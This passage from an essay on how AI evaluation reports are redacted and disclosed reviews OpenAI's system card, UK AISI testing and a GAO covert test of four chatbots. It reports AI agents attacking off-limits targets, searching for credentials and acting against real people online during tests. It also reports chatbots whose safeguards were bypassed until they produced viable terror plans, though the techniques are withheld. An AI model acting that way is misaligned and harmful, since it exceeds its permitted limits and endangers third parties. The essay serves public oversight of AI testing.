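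OpenAI had evidence for that claim. In one test, the company planted an off-limits target beside very difficult hacking tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the target 55.4% of the time at maximum effort, and Astra never did. In a simulation based on 54,218 real coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. A post by the software security company Socket, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, concluded that such findings show better behaviour in the tested settings but don't establish that the model will respect its limits everywhere.

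The word "overall" may therefore be accurate. But the planted-target test and UK AISI's test both measured whether a model would attack something out of bounds during a difficult cybersecurity exercise, and they gave opposite results. Someone who reads only the overview sees the kind of evidence that favours the new model. The overview also omits that Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys.

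OpenAI may not have had the comparison with Sol when it published the card. However, the card's change log has entries for edits on 9, 22 and 29 September, the last a day after UK AISI's report, and the comparison does not appear in any of them.

A second pair of accounts covers an incident during testing by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), in which AI agents acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. The institute counted 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. OpenAI also reports two actions by its model, but it is repeating the institute's finding, so this is weak confirmation. OpenAI adds that the agents had not been told how they could use their internet access, and that UK AISI considered this a possible contributing cause. This detail makes OpenAI's model look better, so it's worth checking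 in the institute's report.

### The GAO's redacted report on four chatbots

The GAO has published a good example of disclosed redaction in an AI evaluation. In spring 2026, its investigators secretly tested whether Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok would help plan a terrorist attack. The report, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, came out on 18 November.

The investigators chose two scenarios, one meant to cause mass casualties and the other economic harm, and randomly assigned two chatbots to each. All four chatbots resisted at first, but each supplied usable information in less than 12 hours of testing, according to MeriTalk (2026).

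The GAO withheld the prompts and the techniques that got past the safeguards. It labelled the chatbots A to D and did not disclose which results belonged to which chatbot. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that the GAO withheld these details because they could help others reproduce the experiments.

That reason is convincing for withholding the prompts and techniques. It is weaker for withholding the chatbots' names, because all four failed, although a name could still help an attacker choose where to start. The GAO could have argued more convincingly that publishing the names would invite readers to compare the chatbots. It agreed with Anthropic's objection that chatbots given different scenarios couldn't be compared.

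A reader can still check the report against the six items:

- *Model version*: Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. "Series" is too vague, because different GPT-5 models may behave differently.
- *Safeguards*: on, since the investigators used the ordinary consumer products.
- *Effort*: under 12 hours for each chatbot. The GAO noted that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.
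- *Number of runs*: one test per chatbot. One success in one attempt has a Wilson interval of 21% to 100%, so the test shows that each chatbot could fail but not how often it would.
- *Success criterion*: plans that experts and the GAO's own checks found "largely viable". The investigators did not test every instruction.
- *Withheld material*: stated, with a reason.

The success criterion is the weakest of these. The investigators assembled the plans from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI complained that the report didn't consistently separate these contributions. The GAO pointed to its description of methods and replied that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that could be used in an attack. Without the transcripts, an outsider can't tell how much of a plan came from the chatbots.

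FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that Anthropic pointed out the GAO had no comparison group working without a chatbot, so it couldn't measure uplift. The GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope.

Readers know about these objections because the GAO printed the companies' letters in its 61-page report. The report also described mistakes in the chatbots' answers. WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) mentions misplaced roads and walls that would have blocked the view of a target. These details make the results less alarming, and an agency that wanted only to frighten Congress would probably have cut them.

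According to one of the letters, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra the requests behind 325 of ChatGPT's responses and reported that the newer model generally refused more often or gave safer answers. Independent researchers can't repeat the test because the prompts are secret, but the GAO could ask a trusted laboratory to do so.

Letters and interviews can also partly reveal what a redaction hides. Kevin Walsh of the GAO said in a video that one company, which he did not name, had discussed more than 300 prompts with the agency. OpenAI's figure of 325 suggests that he meant OpenAI. This does no harm, because it doesn't reveal which plan ChatGPT produced, but an agency that hides names should check everything it releases for such clues.

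Senator Maggie Hassan, who had asked for the GAO report, went further than the agency did when she said that a terrorist could "in less than 12 hours walk away with a concrete playbook". But the GAO's investigators were experienced and had help from experts, and the agency said that the success of a real attack would depend on other circumstances.

### A commitment to a secret report

An agency that can't publish its full report can still use a cryptographic commitment, which relies on a hash, to make it hard for anyone to rewrite the report later.

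A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 256-bit code, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its code. Finding two files with the same code by trial and error would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than any computer could make.

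The agency publishes a hash of the report on the day the scientists finish. If it releases the report five years later, anyone can recalculate the hash, and a match shows that nobody has changed the text since that day.

A plain hash can leak a short secret. Suppose the secret text is "The model succeeded in __ of 500 runs". An outsider could hash all 501 possible versions and see which one matches. The agency should therefore join a long random string r to the report m before hashing them:

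c = H(r ‖ m)

Here H is the hash function, ‖ means "followed by", and c is the published commitment. The agency keeps r secret until it releases the report.

It can also commit to each section separately, which suits a redacted report. Each section mᵢ gets its own random string, and the agency then hashes the list of results:

hᵢ = H(rᵢ ‖ mᵢ) and c = H(h₁ ‖ h₂ ‖ … ‖ hₙ)

If section 3 is secret, the agency publishes the other sections with their random strings, but only the hash h₃ for section 3. A reader can then recalculate c to confirm that the published sections are unchanged and that the secret one has been fixed since the start.

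A matching hash doesn't prove that the report is accurate or complete. An official could remove a finding before the hash is published. The agency could also commit to two versions and later reveal the more convenient one, unless it has to publish a numbered list with one commitment per evaluation. A hash is easy to publish and protects well against later rewriting, but it doesn't force anyone to release the report.

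### People who can read the full text

An independent reader with a security clearance can catch omissions while the report is still secret. The reader would compare the report with the summary and publish a short statement, such as "The report has 20 findings. The summary omits six, four for security and two for length." The public would then know that the summary kept 70% of the findings, without learning what the missing ones were.

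The Independent Reviewer of Britain's terrorism laws has a similar job, reading secret material and writing public reports. The arrangement fails if the agency chooses a friendly reader or can edit the statement. It also fails if the reader sees only officials' shortened version of what the scientists wrote.

Sending the full report to the legislature on the day the summary comes out would let people outside the executive check one against the other. Ideally, the senior members of both main parties would get copies, since a committee led by the government's own party might ignore the findings. An official who wanted to cut a finding would then know that an opponent could read the original. Britain's prime minister received the Zero Energy findings before UK AISI published them, so the institute already shares results with politicians, though only on the government's side.

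The scientists who did the evaluation are best placed to notice a misleading summary. A right of dissent would let them attach a short public note to it. The note has to be attached to the public version. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies produced a secret estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes that recorded which agencies disagreed. The public paper based on it dropped many of the caveats and didn't name the dissenting agencies, as the Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004.

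Dissent is risky in a small organisation, where colleagues can easily guess who wrote an unsigned note. Without protection from dismissal, few scientists would use the right to dissent, so the absence of a note would be weak evidence that they all agreed.

### A date that officials can't move

A fixed release date is the simplest protection against delay. British departments have 12 weeks to publish social research, but that would be too long for AI models, because GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra after about 11 weeks. An agency could instead publish the six items and the main result within a month of the last test, and withhold details of any weakness until the developer has fixed it or a second deadline passes.

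A limit on how long a report can be held keeps the delay short, but the release can still slip past an election, as happened with the GAO's chatbot report. The agency usually lets the member of Congress who requested a report hold it for up to 30 days. The chatbot report is dated 16 October and came out 33 days later, after the November elections. Nothing shows that anyone chose the date because of the elections, and everyone could see how long the delay was.

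A release date and a cleared reader would probably help most, because the date limits delay and the reader can catch omissions. The reader's statement should be due on the same day as the summary, or the review could become another reason to delay the summary.

### Who has to disclose a redaction

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, comes close to requiring AI developers to disclose their redactions. Developers of the most advanced models must publish safety information when they release a new one, and the largest developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. If they do, they must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

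This rule applies to developers but not to the state government. Under the same law, California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious AI incidents, and these reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the office must publish an anonymised annual summary of them without sensitive information, but it doesn't have to describe what it left out.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is also aimed at developers. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models give a full report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. They publish a summary where that is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and may leave out text that would weaken their safety measures or reveal sensitive commercial information.

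The code is weaker than California's rule because it makes publication conditional and doesn't require companies to mark what they removed. It also binds only the companies that sign it. On this subject, the AI Act requires the Commission itself to keep companies' information confidential.

Neither set of rules covers summaries by CAISI or UK AISI. The closest American rule for government is in FOIA, which normally requires an agency that releases a redacted record to show how much it has deleted and under which exemption. But this applies to requested records, not to press releases or web posts. The GAO is part of Congress and so isn't subject to FOIA, but it still told readers what kinds of material it had removed and why. CAISI and UK AISI could do the same without waiting for a law.
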